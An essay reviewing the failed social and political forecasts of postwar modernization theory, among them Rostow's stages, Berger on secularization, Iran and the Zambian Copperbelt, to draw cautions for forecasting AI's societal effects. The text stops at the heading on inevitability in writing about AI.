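# The Failed Forecasts of Postwar Modernization Theory and What They Warn About Forecasting AI's Social and Political Effects

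## What modernization theory was

Modernization theory is a body of mostly American social science, mainly from the 1950s and 1960s. Its proponents held that industrialization, urbanization, education and mass media move societies from a "traditional" to a "modern" condition, with matching changes in politics and values. They expected the countries then emerging from colonial rule to grow richer and more secular, and in time more stable and democratic. Many of the political expectations failed. People who forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to work, government and values also reason from a technical change to its social results, so they may be able to learn from these failures.

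The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2011), in *Samuel Huntington's Legacy*, called modernization theory probably the most ambitious American attempt at "an integrated, empirical theory of human social change" and traced its roots to late 19th-century Europe. The historian Nick Cullather, in *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory*, traces those roots further back, to John Stuart Mill and Auguste Comte, who thought societies climb through successive stages toward something like industrial Europe. According to Cullather, the anthropologist Robert Redfield was the first to use the word "modernization", in 1930, to describe urbanization, literacy, secularization and the breakup of the family as linked processes.

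The word "modernization" came into general use only after the Second World War. According to the sociologist Daniel Lerner's part of *Modernization*, an encyclopedia entry by Lerner, Coleman and Dore, writers first described India as Anglicized and Indochina as Gallicized, then spoke of Europeanization and later Westernization, but found each term too parochial. "Modernization" could also cover Japan and the Soviet Union.

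### The setting

After 1945 the European and Japanese empires collapsed, and American officials had to consider how two-thirds of the world's population would align itself. The new governments wanted to industrialize quickly. The Soviet Union offered one model, since it had industrialized under Stalin and then defeated Germany. Marx's and Lenin's attacks on imperialism also appealed to people who had lived under it. In January 1949 President Truman announced Point Four, a program of technical aid to "underdeveloped" areas. Nationalist China fell to the Communists the same year despite American help.

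Point Four began with little theory. Cullather quotes an agricultural adviser who believed that a few more hours in one village in northern Thailand might have changed farming for hundreds of miles around. Officials lacked a general account of how poor countries become rich, and they wanted one that did not require communism. American social scientists set out to supply it. The economist Walt Rostow made the rivalry with Marx explicit by subtitling his 1960 book *A Non-Communist Manifesto*.

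### Centres and authors

Much of the work came from three places. The first was Harvard's Department of Social Relations, which opened in 1946 and brought together sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists. Its leading figure, Talcott Parsons, contributed the general theory that societies are systems of interdependent parts, which social scientists can analyze and compare. Edward Shils, a sociologist who wrote with Parsons and worked with the MIT group, applied these ideas to the elites and regimes of the new states.

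The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which connects foundations with university researchers, set up its Committee on Comparative Politics in 1953 or 1954 (histories differ). An SSRC conference notice lists Lucian Pye as chairman in 1963 and Gabriel Almond as a member. Almond proposed a common set of political functions so that scholars could compare a tribal council with a parliament. Pye studied the psychology of new nations and used the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's idea of the identity crisis to explain communism in Southeast Asia.

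The third centre was the Center for International Studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the economist Max Millikan founded in 1951 with government and foundation money. Its members worked in teams on problems that policymakers had raised, and they usually sent their findings to federal agencies as classified memoranda before publishing them. Rostow described growth as a sequence of five stages. Lerner, drawing on surveys in the Middle East, argued that newspapers, radio and film teach people to imagine lives other than their own. Seymour Martin Lipset, who worked outside the three centres at Berkeley, contributed the best-known statistical evidence. His 1959 tables showed that richer and better-schooled countries were more often democracies.

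These ideas also reached government. Rostow joined John F. Kennedy's circle of advisers in 1958. In the first year of his presidency, Kennedy launched the Alliance for Progress (an aid program for Latin America), the Peace Corps and the Agency for International Development. In Cullather's account, the foreign aid effort took its design and rationale from modernization theory.

### The argument, step by step

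The argument starts with a society adopting machinery and new sources of power, which raises output per head. Lerner called economic performance the "hard core" of the similarities among modern societies because it was the easiest measure for ranking countries.

The sociologist Marion Levy (1955) argued in *Some Social Obstacles to "Capital Formation" in "Underdeveloped Areas"* that a country adopting industrial technology must also change its social structure. A peasant with a malarial chill can stop for an hour or two and make up the time at night, but on an assembly line somebody has to take the sick worker's place at once. A country that wants factories therefore needs public health programs. For similar reasons, it needs schools, roads, and managers who hire for skill rather than kinship. Each of these disturbs older arrangements. Levy thought that in China the family looked after the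 aged and held the system of social control together, so wages earned outside the family put both at risk. He called it the "first level of naïveté" to believe that a country could import the latest technology without the social setting it came from.

The third step concerns personality. Lerner argued that an economy cannot keep growing unless its people have skills and values that fit it. He called the key trait empathy, the capacity to put oneself in another person's situation, including a better one. The psychologist David McClelland thought the key trait was a need for achievement. According to Cullather, a common assumption of the time was that this psychological change was the hardest part of the transition, and that progress would follow by itself once people had dropped their old habits of thought.

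Politics comes last. People who read, travel and hold opinions on public affairs want to take part in them, and Lerner and colleagues listed public participation, "or at least democratic representation", among the marks of modernity. In *Political Modernization*, Samuel Huntington, a political scientist who became the theory's best-known critic, wrote that authority gathers in national institutions, specialized offices grow and participation widens. None of these changes amounts to democracy, and in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968, excerpted in Roberts and Hite's 2007 *The Globalization and Development Reader*), Huntington credited the Soviet Union, along with the United States and Britain, with a high degree of popular participation in public affairs.

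American officials of the 1950s held a version of the argument that left out the middle steps. According to Huntington, they assumed that "economic assistance promotes economic development, economic development promotes political stability".

The political step also had the least evidence behind it. Levy could name only three latecomers that had modernized with great success, Japan, Germany and Russia, and remarked that all three had tended to get into trouble with their neighbours. Industrial growth by itself had not produced a lasting democracy in any of them. Lerner wrote that scholars largely agreed on the components of modernization but not on how they interact or in what sequence they come. Without that knowledge, nobody could predict how long after industrialization a working parliament would appear.

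### "Traditional" and "modern"

Modernization theorists described how societies move from traditional to modern, and they defined the two as opposites. In Huntington's summary of their view, the essential difference was how much control people had over their natural and social environment. They believed that traditional people expected continuity and doubted that anyone could change much, while modern people thought change was possible and desirable and trusted themselves to direct it. Huntington guessed that by the late 1960s political scientists were using "modern" and "traditional" ten times as often as "constitutional" and "totalitarian".

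Parsons gave the contrast its most exact form in five pairs of opposites, the pattern variables. Each pair is a choice that a society has to settle for any social role, such as doctor, cousin or tax collector. The reference site Sociology Index, in *Pattern Variables*, gives the traditional side of each pair first:

- Affectivity or affective neutrality: may people in the role act on their feelings, or must they hold them back?
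- Diffuseness or specificity: does the relationship cover the whole of life, as between relatives, or a single matter, as between a clerk and a customer?
- Particularism or universalism: do duties depend on a personal tie ("I must help him because he is my friend"), or does one rule bind everybody, as with the duty to keep a contract?
- Ascription or achievement: does a person hold a position because of birth, sex or age, or because of performance?
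- Collectivity orientation or self-orientation: does the role put the group's interest first, or leave room for private interests?

Parsons built the five pairs to classify roles. Choosing one option from each pair gives 32 possible combinations, and "traditional" and "modern" describe only two of them, one with every option from the left and one with every option from the right. Real roles can mix options from both sides. For example, Parsons illustrated the subordination of private interests with a public official who must keep personal finances out of policy decisions. Such an official belongs in a modern bureaucracy, but the pair as listed puts the collective option on the traditional side.

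Whole societies fit the contrast no better. The sociologist Reinhard Bendix (1966), in *Towards a Definition of Modernization*, thought Parsons's version of it the most useful one available, but showed where it fails. Traditional Europe had a strong universalist element in the Christian faith and the Catholic church. China had universalist elements in Confucianism and its examination system, whereas Hindu religion and caste made India extremely particularist. Bendix thought it useless to give "tradition" a single meaning across such different cases.

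Bendix also described how scholars turn a pair of lists into a prediction. One scholar notices that kinship ties weakened in the West as industry grew, and writes "weak kinship ties" in the modern column. The column is a simplification, what Max Weber called an ideal type, and leaves out the many places where family ties stayed strong while industry grew. A second scholar then reads the column as a law and, without new evidence, announces that a poor country will not develop unless its kinship ties weaken. In 1955, Levy went as far as forecasting that developing areas were far more likely to move toward the social structure of the modern West than to keep their own patterns or combine the two.

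### Huntington's nine features

Huntington's *The Change to Change* (1971), a sceptic's review of the field, lists nine features that most writers on modernization attributed to the process, openly or by implication. Roberts and Hite reprint the list. The right-hand column below shows whether each feature implies a claim about the future.

| Feature | What the theorists meant | A claim about the future? |
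|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | The move from tradition to modernity changes human life totally, on the scale of the move from nomadic life to settled farming. | No. It describes the size of the change. |
| Complex | The change has many parts, including industry, cities, literacy, media, secularization and political participation. | No. |
| Systemic | The parts affect one another, so a change in one goes with changes in the rest. | Partly. It yields a forecast wherever some parts have changed and others have not. |
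| Global | The process began in Europe and now reaches everywhere. Every society is modern or becoming modern. | Partly. "Becoming" takes the outcome for granted. |
| Lengthy | The West needed centuries. Latecomers will need less time, but still generations. | Yes. |
| Phased | All societies will go through essentially the same stages, so observers can rank them by how far they have come. | Yes. |
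| Homogenizing | Modern societies share basic features and tend to converge, perhaps in the end on a world state. | Yes. |
| Irreversible | Breakdowns are temporary. A society that reaches a certain level of urbanization, literacy or industry in one decade will not fall far below it in the next. | Yes. |
| Progressive | The transition is painful, but modernity is inevitable and in the long run improves human well-being. | Yes, together with a value judgement. |

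Some of these forecasts are much easier to test than others. The forecast that modernization is irreversible specifies measurable quantities and a period of ten years, so a census could refute it. The forecast of greater well-being "in the long run" has no deadline, so its defenders can always say that not enough time has passed.

Neither democracy nor political stability is among the nine. The closest is the expansion of political participation, which is one component of the "complex" process. The political forecasts depended on the claim that modernization is systemic. If politics is one part of modernization and the parts move together, then a country with new factories and schools should eventually have a new kind of government too. Lerner had written that the elements of modernization went together because "in some historic sense" they had to.

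### Societal forecasts and capability forecasts

Forecasts about AI come in two kinds that are easily confused. A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, and when. An AI societal forecast is a claim about what AI will do to politics, work, institutions or values. An invented example of a capability forecast is "By the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to run a clinical trial from design to final report without human help." An invented example of a societal forecast is "By 2040 the spread of AI will have made authoritarian governments rarer." Confirming the first in every detail would tell researchers very little about the second.

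The comparison with modernization theory concerns societal forecasts, because those are the kind the theorists made. They already knew what a radio could do. Radios were still scarce in the Congo and India in the late 1950s, with 1 and 3 per 1,000 people by the figures Bendix collected, against one per person in the United States, but anyone could buy a set and hear what it did. Lerner and the others had to predict how the listeners would change, and what sort of government they would then want and get. We can therefore learn little from the postwar record about how fast AI systems will improve. A societal forecast about AI that fails only because the systems arrive ten years late fails for a different reason than Lerner's did.

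## What its authors forecast and what happened by 1980

Modernization theorists seldom predicted what would happen in a particular country by a particular year. Most of what critics later judged as their forecasts were undated expectations that followed from the theory, such as the expectation that richer countries would become democracies. Officials added hopes, often as targets. The charter of the Alliance for Progress (1961) promised every child in Latin America access to six years of primary school by 1970, but several countries were still far from that in 1970. A missed target is weaker evidence against a theory than a missed forecast, because governments sometimes announce targets they do not expect to meet.

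### Forecasts with a date

Rostow (1960) looked furthest ahead. *The Stages of Economic Growth* placed every society in one of five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption. Take-off is the decade or two in which growth becomes a country's normal condition. A mature economy has the technology and skill to make anything it chooses, though not everything. Rostow estimated from the history of the early industrializers that maturity arrives about sixty years after take-off begins, and he dated the Indian and Chinese take-offs from 1952. That puts maturity at 2012, close to his forecast that India and China would be "mature powers" by 2000 or 2010.

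Anyone scoring this forecast in 1980 would probably have expected it to fail. China had been through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and then through the Cultural Revolution, and India's income per head had grown by only about 1.5% a year since independence. Thirty years later the forecast looked much better. The economist Robert Fogel (2009), in *The Impact of the Asian Miracle on the Theory of Economic Growth*, wrote of the "spectacular advances" of China, India and Southeast Asia, and in 2010 China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy. India is harder to judge, because it launched its own satellites and exported software while about half of its workers still farmed.

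The sixty-year interval was less accurate elsewhere. Rostow also put Turkey and Argentina in the take-off stage, as *Historical growth modelling* recounts, and he dated both take-offs from the 1930s. By the same arithmetic, both countries should have matured in the 1990s. Argentina began that decade in hyperinflation and defaulted on its debts soon after the decade ended. Rostow's success with China was also partly luck, since most of the country's growth came after its leaders changed their economic policy in 1978, 26 years after his starting date.

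Andrew Kamarck, who directed the World Bank's economics department, chose a nearer date in *The Economics of African Development* (1967). He wrote the book partly at the University of California, where he worked with James Coleman, a political scientist who had edited a book on developing areas with Almond. Kamarck set a goal of $400 in income per head. According to Hosomi (1967), in *アフリカ開発の経済学*, a Japanese review of the book, he thought that Ghana, Senegal, the Ivory Coast, Gabon and Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), among others, could reach it by 1980. Income per head would have to rise by 5% a year, which meant economic growth of 7% because the population was growing by about 2%. Kamarck admitted that this was fast even by the postwar standards of rich countries, but pointed out that Japan, Taiwan and Israel had managed it in the 1950s.

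*Economic Atrophy*, an article on the decline of African economies, reports that from 1960 to 1981 real income per head grew by an average of 2.3% a year in the Ivory Coast and 1.0% in Zimbabwe, and shrank by 0.3% a year in Senegal and 1.1% in Ghana. None of these four countries reached even half of the 5% growth Kamarck had called for, though the comparison is rough because the period starts seven years before his book. Gabon, which the article does not list, grew rich on oil.

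Easterly and Levine revisited Kamarck's forecast thirty years later in *Africa's Growth Tragedy* (1997). They cite seven African countries that he thought had the potential to grow by 7% a year or more, and report that income per head in Africa did not grow, on average, between 1965 and 1990. They found that slow growth went with low schooling, political instability, weak financial systems and poor infrastructure, and they attributed much of this to ethnic fragmentation. National development plans drawn up around independence had also envisaged rapid growth across the continent (Ndulu and O'Connell 1999).

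A defender of Kamarck could reply that he had written about potential, which the seven countries had but wasted, and no growth record could disprove that reply.

In February 1968 Peter Berger, a sociologist of religion, told the *New York Times* that by the 21st century religious believers were "likely to be found only in small sects, huddled together" against a worldwide secular culture. (The blog post *Not So Fast* (2013) takes this quotation from a book by the sociologist Rodney Stark.) He compared the believer's position to that of a Tibetan astrologer on a long visit to an American university.

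By 1974 Berger had begun to suspect that he and others had overestimated how far secularization had gone and how irreversible it was. In 1999 he withdrew the theory altogether, writing that the world was "as furiously religious as it ever was" (quoted in the *National Catholic Register*'s review, *Secularization's Dying Days*). His evidence included the growth of Islam and of evangelical Christianity, especially its Pentecostal churches. Berger (2015) attributed his change of mind to a reassessment of the evidence and said that his own religious position, an "incurable Lutheranism", had not changed.

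The British sociologist Steve Bruce, who still holds that more modernity means less religion, called this recantation unnecessary. Bruce has a good case for Western Europe, where churchgoing kept falling and which Berger came to treat as an exception. But the 1968 forecast was about the whole world, and it failed at that scale.

The forecast also misled people who acted on it. In *Secularism in Retreat*, Berger described religious communities that had taken secularization for granted. Some fought modern ideas wherever they could, and others adapted their beliefs to them. He thought both strategies had had "very doubtful results" because they started from a mistaken view of the world.

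### Democracies lost

The expectation that most countries would become democracies rested on Lipset's tables and on the systemic view of modernization, but no modernization theorist named a year by which it would happen. During the 1960s, incomes rose in most regions while the number of democracies fell. Huntington (1991) counted 36 democracies in 1962 and 30 by 1975. Their share of all countries fell from 32% to about a quarter, partly because decolonization had created many new states.

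A net figure of six understates the losses, since some countries became democracies while others stopped being democracies. In his book *The Third Wave*, also from 1991, Huntington cited an estimate that a third of the 32 working democracies of 1958 had become authoritarian by the mid-1970s. He also cited a count of governments that had come to power through a coup, which rose from 13 in 1962 to 38 in 1975. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, democracy broke down in more than 20 developing countries in these years. Such totals depend on whether one counts a young and shaky regime as a democracy, but all of them indicate that democracy declined.

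By the end of 1969, armies had carried out successful coups in 11 of 29 former British and French colonies in Africa, most of which had been independent for less than ten years. These coups count only slightly against the theory, because its authors thought such countries were at the very beginning of modernization.

South America fits the forecasts less well. Lipset had placed Argentina, Brazil and Chile in the more democratic group of Latin American countries, and all three were richer and more industrial than most of their neighbours. The Brazilian army took power in 1964 and kept it until 1985. Argentina's generals overthrew elected governments in 1966 and 1976. Chile had changed governments by election for four decades until General Augusto Pinochet's coup in September 1973. Some political scientists later argued that industrialization itself had helped bring these regimes about.

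India's income per head was roughly a tenth of Argentina's, and most of its adults could not read, yet it held national elections regularly from 1951–52. The one serious break came in June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. She called an election in early 1977, lost it and left office. Someone forecasting only from the two countries' incomes in 1960 would have wrongly expected Argentina, rather than India, to survive as a democracy.

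Politics departed from the expected path through revolutions as well as coups. *The Authoritarian Origins of the Third Wave* (2025) argues that the only worldwide wave of regime change in the mid-1970s consisted of peasant-led communist revolutions against decaying right-wing dictatorships. Portugal, Greece and Spain did become democracies between 1974 and 1978, but few people at the time saw them as the start of a general trend.

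### Iran

Iran had the kind of government under which the theory should have held. Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah, wanted to modernize the country from above, and had American support and a large oil income. In 1963 he launched the "White Revolution", a program that broke up large estates to give land to peasants, gave women the vote, and sent conscripts with a secondary education to teach in the villages. When the price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74, the government sped up its spending. Between the 1956 and 1976 censuses, the share of Iranians living in towns rose from about 31% to 47%, and the share who were literate rose from about 15% to nearly half. Iran was doing very well on the measures Lerner had used to rank countries in the 1950s.

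The Shah did not open up the political system. His secret police, SAVAK, pursued opponents at home and abroad, and in 1975 he replaced the existing parties with a single one. Most foreign observers thought Iran was stable. At a state dinner in Tehran on New Year's Eve 1977, President Carter called it "an island of stability" in a troubled region. As late as August 1978, CIA analysts judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation.

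By then the protests were seven months old. In January 1978 a newspaper had printed an attack on Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric the Shah had exiled in 1964. Seminary students in the city of Qom demonstrated, and the police shot several of them dead. Shi'ite Muslims commemorate the dead forty days after a death, so each round of killings gave the opposition an occasion to gather again. In September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran. Oil workers went on strike in the autumn and cut off the government's main source of income. The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, Khomeini returned on 1 February, and ten days later the army declared itself neutral. By the official count, 98% of voters approved an Islamic republic in a referendum at the end of March. The constitution adopted that December gave a cleric authority over the elected president and parliament.

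The Iranian revolution was consistent with some of what modernization theorists believed. Millions of Iranians wanted a say in public affairs, as Lerner had expected, and students and oil workers were among the Shah's most active opponents. But Lerner had also assumed that modern media would weaken traditional authority, whereas Khomeini's followers copied his sermons onto cassettes and played them across the country. Political participation widened, as the theorists had predicted, but many of the new participants helped put clergymen in power.

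Huntington's analysis held up better than most. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* he had described a "king's dilemma", in which a monarch has to concentrate power to reform a country and then finds it very hard to share that power with the new groups the reforms create. He had seen that successful modernization might itself endanger the throne, though he did not say when the Shah would fall.

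### The Zambian Copperbelt

Iran's politics surprised the forecasters even as its economy grew, but in Zambia the economy itself declined. Large-scale copper mining began around 1930 in the north of the country, then the British protectorate of Northern Rhodesia. According to Seekings and Tembo (2022), in *The Economic History of Zambia*, real income per head tripled between about 1931 and 1965. By then, one year after independence, it was higher than in almost any other country in sub-Saharan Africa except South Africa.

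Anthropologists at the Rhodes-Livingstone Institute, a research centre in the colony, studied the men who came to work in the mines and argued that they were becoming townspeople. Colonial governments found it convenient to regard these miners as tribesmen on a short visit, since visitors had no claim to decent housing. Hillman's (2000) review of *Expectations of Modernity* lists the signs of change that mattered most in the anthropologists' work: how permanently people lived in town, whether the nuclear family was replacing descent through the mother's line, and whether people took up Western food, dress and music. In 1941 Godfrey Wilson, an anthropologist at the institute, wrote that Africans in the colony had just entered a "world society". He interpreted their evening dress and ballroom dancing as a claim to be respected as members of that society.

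In the mid-1970s the price of copper fell and output shrank, and Seekings and Tembo add that the government managed the economy badly. The state borrowed to cover the gap, which Hillman thinks only prolonged the adjustment. The growth rates in *Economic Atrophy* imply that real income per head in 1981 was about the same as in 1960. By 2000 it was half its 1965 level.

The American anthropologist James Ferguson did fieldwork among the miners in the late 1980s and described what he found in *Expectations of Modernity* (1999). *Desconnexió global*, his essay published in Catalan about the book, shows that each of the processes scholars had named with words ending in "-ization" had reversed. Industry closed, and migrants from the villages began to go back. Mass layoffs broke up the working class that the mines had created. After the state sold the mines, the policy of replacing white managers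 with Zambians gave way to hiring white expatriates again. Younger Zambians could expect shorter lives and less schooling than their parents.

Ferguson also records what the decline felt like. In 1989 he asked a young union official why people in Kitwe still used the colonial names "first class" and "second class" for the town's two shopping districts. The official said it was only a name, then added with a bitter laugh that everything was second class now. In the 1970s British Caledonian, Lufthansa and Alitalia had flown to Lusaka, the capital, and Zambia Airways had sent its own pilots to London, Frankfurt and New York. By the late 1990s the national airline no longer existed, and the only service from Lusaka to another continent was a British Airways flight to London three times a week.

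Ferguson distinguishes places that have never been connected from places that have lost their connection. A theory of stages puts both at the same early point, with the same stages ahead. But the Zambians of 1990 had already had the wages and the hospitals, and knew what they had lost. Ferguson does not propose a law of decline to replace the law of progress. He thinks it is as wrong to say that Africa is now collapsing as it was to say in the 1960s that it was succeeding.

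Zambia offers a fair test of the claim that modernization is irreversible. The claim failed badly for income but mostly held for urbanization. Census figures show that the share of Zambians living in towns slipped from about 40% in 1980 to 38% in 1990 and 35% in 2000. Dependence on mining alone does not explain the outcome, because Botswana also depended on mining, and its income per head went from half of Zambia's in 1965 to nine times as much in 2010.

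### Did the critics attack a caricature?

Some historians think the critics invented the view they attacked. In *The historiography of transition on the Zambian copperbelt*, a reply to Ferguson's early articles, the historian Hugh Macmillan argues that none of the major writers on the region held the "modernist narrative" that Ferguson attributes to them. He says that none of them seriously denied that miners kept their ties to the villages, and that their lasting worries were the terms of trade between town and country and towns that grew too fast.

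The general theorists also hedged. Lipset warned in 1959 that his figures did not justify the liberal hope that more wealth and schooling would necessarily spread democracy. Rostow wrote that it was too soon to judge whether the Indian and Chinese take-offs would succeed. Lerner left open the order in which changes would occur.

A critic who leaves out these hedges is unfair to the authors. But the simple version also had believers. American officials gave out aid based on it, and Levy had openly expected developing areas to move toward Western social structure. Berger said that he had been wrong, along with nearly everyone else who worked on religion in the 1950s and 1960s, and he never complained that anyone had misread him.

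Because of hedging and missing dates, how accurate the forecasts look depends heavily on who scores them. The main forecasts and expectations below are each judged twice, once as a critic might and once as a sympathetic reader might.

| Forecast or expectation | Strict verdict | Generous verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rostow, 1960: India and China will be "mature powers" by 2000 or 2010 | Right on China, doubtful on India | Right |
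| Kamarck, 1967: several African countries can reach $400 a head by 1980 | Growth far too slow in four of the five countries named above | No verdict, since he said only that they could |
| Berger, 1968: by the 21st century believers will survive only in small sects | Wrong | Right about the direction in Western Europe |
| Levy, 1955: developing areas will move toward Western social structure | No date, so no verdict | Right on schools, factories and wage labour |
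| Implied: growth brings democracy | Wrong in Brazil, Argentina and Chile as of 1980 | Too early to say in 1980 |
| Implied: growth brings political stability | Wrong in Iran | Unrest belongs to the transition |
| Implied: modernization is irreversible | Wrong on Zambian incomes | Breakdowns are temporary, and Zambia grew again after 2000 |

If we read the theorists generously, as setting no deadline, hardly anything that happened by 1980 counts against them. But a forecaster who sets no deadline also deserves little credit when a country does become democratic. Berger risked being proved wrong by naming the 21st century. That made his forecast more useful, because he and others could see that it had failed and ask why.

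These rows also don't show what share of modernization theorists' forecasts came true, because critics remember the spectacular failures and nobody has drawn a random sample of the predictions. Many of the less dramatic ones were right. Between 1950 and 1980 the populations of most poor countries became more urban and more literate, and average life expectancy in the developing world rose from a little over 40 years to nearly 60. Radio reached villages that had never had a newspaper. Rapid industrial growth proved possible outside the West, though Project Syndicate's *Development 3.0* (2014) notes that only a handful of East Asian economies rose from low to high income.

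South Korea was one of them. It followed the economic part of the theory about as closely as any country did, with fast-growing industry, near-universal primary schooling and rapid migration to the cities. General Park Chung-hee, who had seized power in 1961, ruled until his intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979. Less than two months later another general, Chun Doo-hwan, took control of the army, and he became president in September 1980.

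## Teleology: treating the present as a stage toward a known end

In 1980 South Korea was an industrial country under military rule. A believer in modernization theory could have called it a country on its way to democracy. That description is teleological because it explains the present by an end state the country is supposedly heading toward. The believer would have been right in the end, since South Koreans won a direct presidential election in 1987 after weeks of mass protest. But the same reasoning applied to every other industrializing dictatorship of 1980, and it gave no date or cause for the change.

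Explaining things by their ends is sometimes correct. Bricks lie on a building site because a builder intends to make a house with them. But a society contains many people with different plans, so a forecaster who explains it by its end has to show why their combined efforts should lead to one known result.

### Three similar kinds of reasoning

Determinism is the belief that earlier causes fix what happens next, which doesn't require events to be moving toward a particular end. Meteorologists, for example, explain storms by physical laws without treating them as stages toward a final state of the weather.

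Trend extrapolation extends a series of past measurements. The nonprofit METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% success. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made from this series in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40, because the recent pace looked faster.

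A directional claim is a claim that change tends one way, without a fixed end state or a required order of stages. Steve Bruce makes one when he says that more modernity means less religion. In 1968, Berger went further and forecast an end state, a secular world with a few small sects left.

It's often easiest to tell these apart by asking what evidence would make the forecaster give up.

| Reasoning | Example | What would count against it |
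|---|---|---|
| Teleology | South Korea's generals are a phase on the way to democracy. | Very little, because any other outcome can pass as a delay. |
| Determinism | Given the copper price and the state's debts, Zambia's decline had to follow. | The same causes with a different outcome. |
| Trend extrapolation | The longest time horizon will be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. | A very different measurement on that date. |
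| Directional claim | More modernity means less religion. | Many societies that modernize and become more religious. |

### Rostow's five stages

Rostow describes his five stages of growth through a mix of science, politics, industry and consumption. In his traditional society, people lack modern science, so output per head has a ceiling and most of them farm. The preconditions for take-off often begin when a stronger foreign power humiliates the country. Its leaders then build a central state, banks and roads. The drive to maturity follows take-off, as industry spreads from the first few sectors to the rest. In the age of high mass consumption, ordinary families buy cars and suburban houses, as Americans did in the 1920s.

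In his account, every society followed the same route until near the end, when a mature society could choose to spend its wealth on power abroad, a welfare state or private consumption.

Take-off was the stage that Rostow defined most exactly. He gave three conditions:

1. Productive investment rises from 5% or less of national income to over 10%.
2. One or more substantial manufacturing sectors grow fast.
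3. Political and social institutions exist, or quickly emerge, that keep the growth going.

The figures in the first condition come from Rostow's assumption that a poor country needs about $3.50 of new capital to produce one extra dollar of output a year. The growth rate is then the share of income invested divided by 3.5. A country that invests 5% of its income grows by about 1.4% a year, and population growth of 1% to 1.5% absorbs nearly all of that. A country that invests 10.5% grows by 3% and has about 2% left for higher incomes.

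The third condition introduces the teleology, because nobody can tell whether institutions "keep the growth going" until the growth has kept going. If a country grows for twenty years and then stalls, a defender of the scheme can say that the country never took off. By this reading, Argentina's later troubles would only show that Rostow had classified it too early.

The investment condition, by contrast, can be tested, and Simon Kuznets, an economist who had done much to create modern national accounts, tested it. His *Notes on the Take-off*, published in 1963 in a conference volume that Rostow edited, set out requirements for any theory of stages. Each stage must have features that can be checked and that are not equally present in the stages before and after it. The theorist must also explain how one stage leads to the next.

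Kuznets then checked Rostow's take-off dates against the national accounts of countries with long enough records. If Rostow was right, the accounts should show the investment share doubling within two or three decades and the growth of total output roughly doubling too. Kuznets found neither, and concluded that "the available evidence lends no support to his suggestions". Investment shares had mostly risen over much longer periods.

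Rostow modeled his scheme on Britain, whose take-off he dated to 1783–1802. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian who revised the British figures in the 1980s, put the investment share at about 6% in 1760, 8% in 1800 and a little over 10% by the 1830s. The rise Rostow described did take place, but it took about seventy years.

Rostow replied that national totals hide what matters, because a take-off begins in a few leading sectors such as cotton or railways. This is a reasonable point about economic history, but in making it he gave up the number that had made his theory testable.

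India later met Rostow's first condition, roughly doubling its investment share between the early 1950s and the late 1970s, but its income per head kept growing slowly. Each rupee invested produced much less output than Rostow had assumed.

### Late starters take other routes

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, rejected the idea that all countries develop along a common route. Marx had remarked that an industrial country shows a less developed one the image of its future. In a 1952 essay, reprinted in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron called this a half-truth. A country that industrializes late faces competitors who already have factories, and it can borrow their technology, so it has reasons to develop differently.

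He compared how European countries paid for industry. English factory owners could start small and use their own profits or merchants' money. German industry began later, when a competitive steelworks cost far more, and large banks supplied long-term capital and often supervised the firms. Russia was poorer still, and few people there trusted a bank with their savings. In the 1890s the state financed industry instead, by taxing the peasants heavily and buying rails and locomotives from the new works.

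Gerschenkron drew several expectations from such cases. The more backward a country is at the start, the faster its industry then grows, the larger its plants are, and the more it favours heavy industry over consumer goods. Banks or the state also play a bigger part. A missing precondition need not stop a country, because it may find a substitute.

These are directional claims, and some of them failed too. Bulgaria was very backward and its government tried to promote industry, but Gerschenkron found no great spurt there before the Second World War. He also had no agreed measure of backwardness, which makes it easy to fit the pattern to a country afterwards. Still, his account explains how Rostow could get the dates roughly right for some countries but the sequence wrong, as in Russia, which built giant metalworks before it had prosperous farmers.

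### Popper's argument against predicting history

Kuznets and Gerschenkron objected to a particular set of stages. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no such scheme could work. In the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism* he gave a short argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
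3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people dispute the first premise. On the second, Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a scientist could work out today the full content of a theory that somebody will discover in 2035, the scientist would have discovered it today, and it would no longer be a discovery of 2035.

The Iranian revolution illustrates Popper's point. Lerner published *The Passing of Traditional Society*, his main study of the Middle East, in 1958, five years before Philips introduced the compact cassette. He could not have considered what a banned cleric might do with a cheap tape that anyone could copy at home.

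Taken literally, though, Popper's argument would rule out forecasts that people can make. Demographers can say fairly closely how many forty-year-olds there will be in 2050, because all of them are already alive. Popper accepted forecasts of this sort. He wrote that his argument rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge can affect the outcome, and that social scientists may still predict what will happen under stated conditions. His first two steps therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one he first states in the third.

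The second premise also needs narrowing, because a person can predict how fast knowledge will grow without knowing what it will contain. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would go on doubling every year for ten years. He came close without knowing most of the inventions that would make it happen. Popper did not deny that such trends exist, but he objected that people mistake them for laws, even though a trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if the conditions behind it change.

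The surviving argument is against forecasts that depend on the content of future discoveries. It weakens Rostow's forecast only moderately, because he expected poor countries to adopt machines that richer ones already had. It is a stronger objection to detailed forecasts of society after superintelligent AI, which depend on what the AI discovers and what people then invent in response.

### Inevitability in writing about AI

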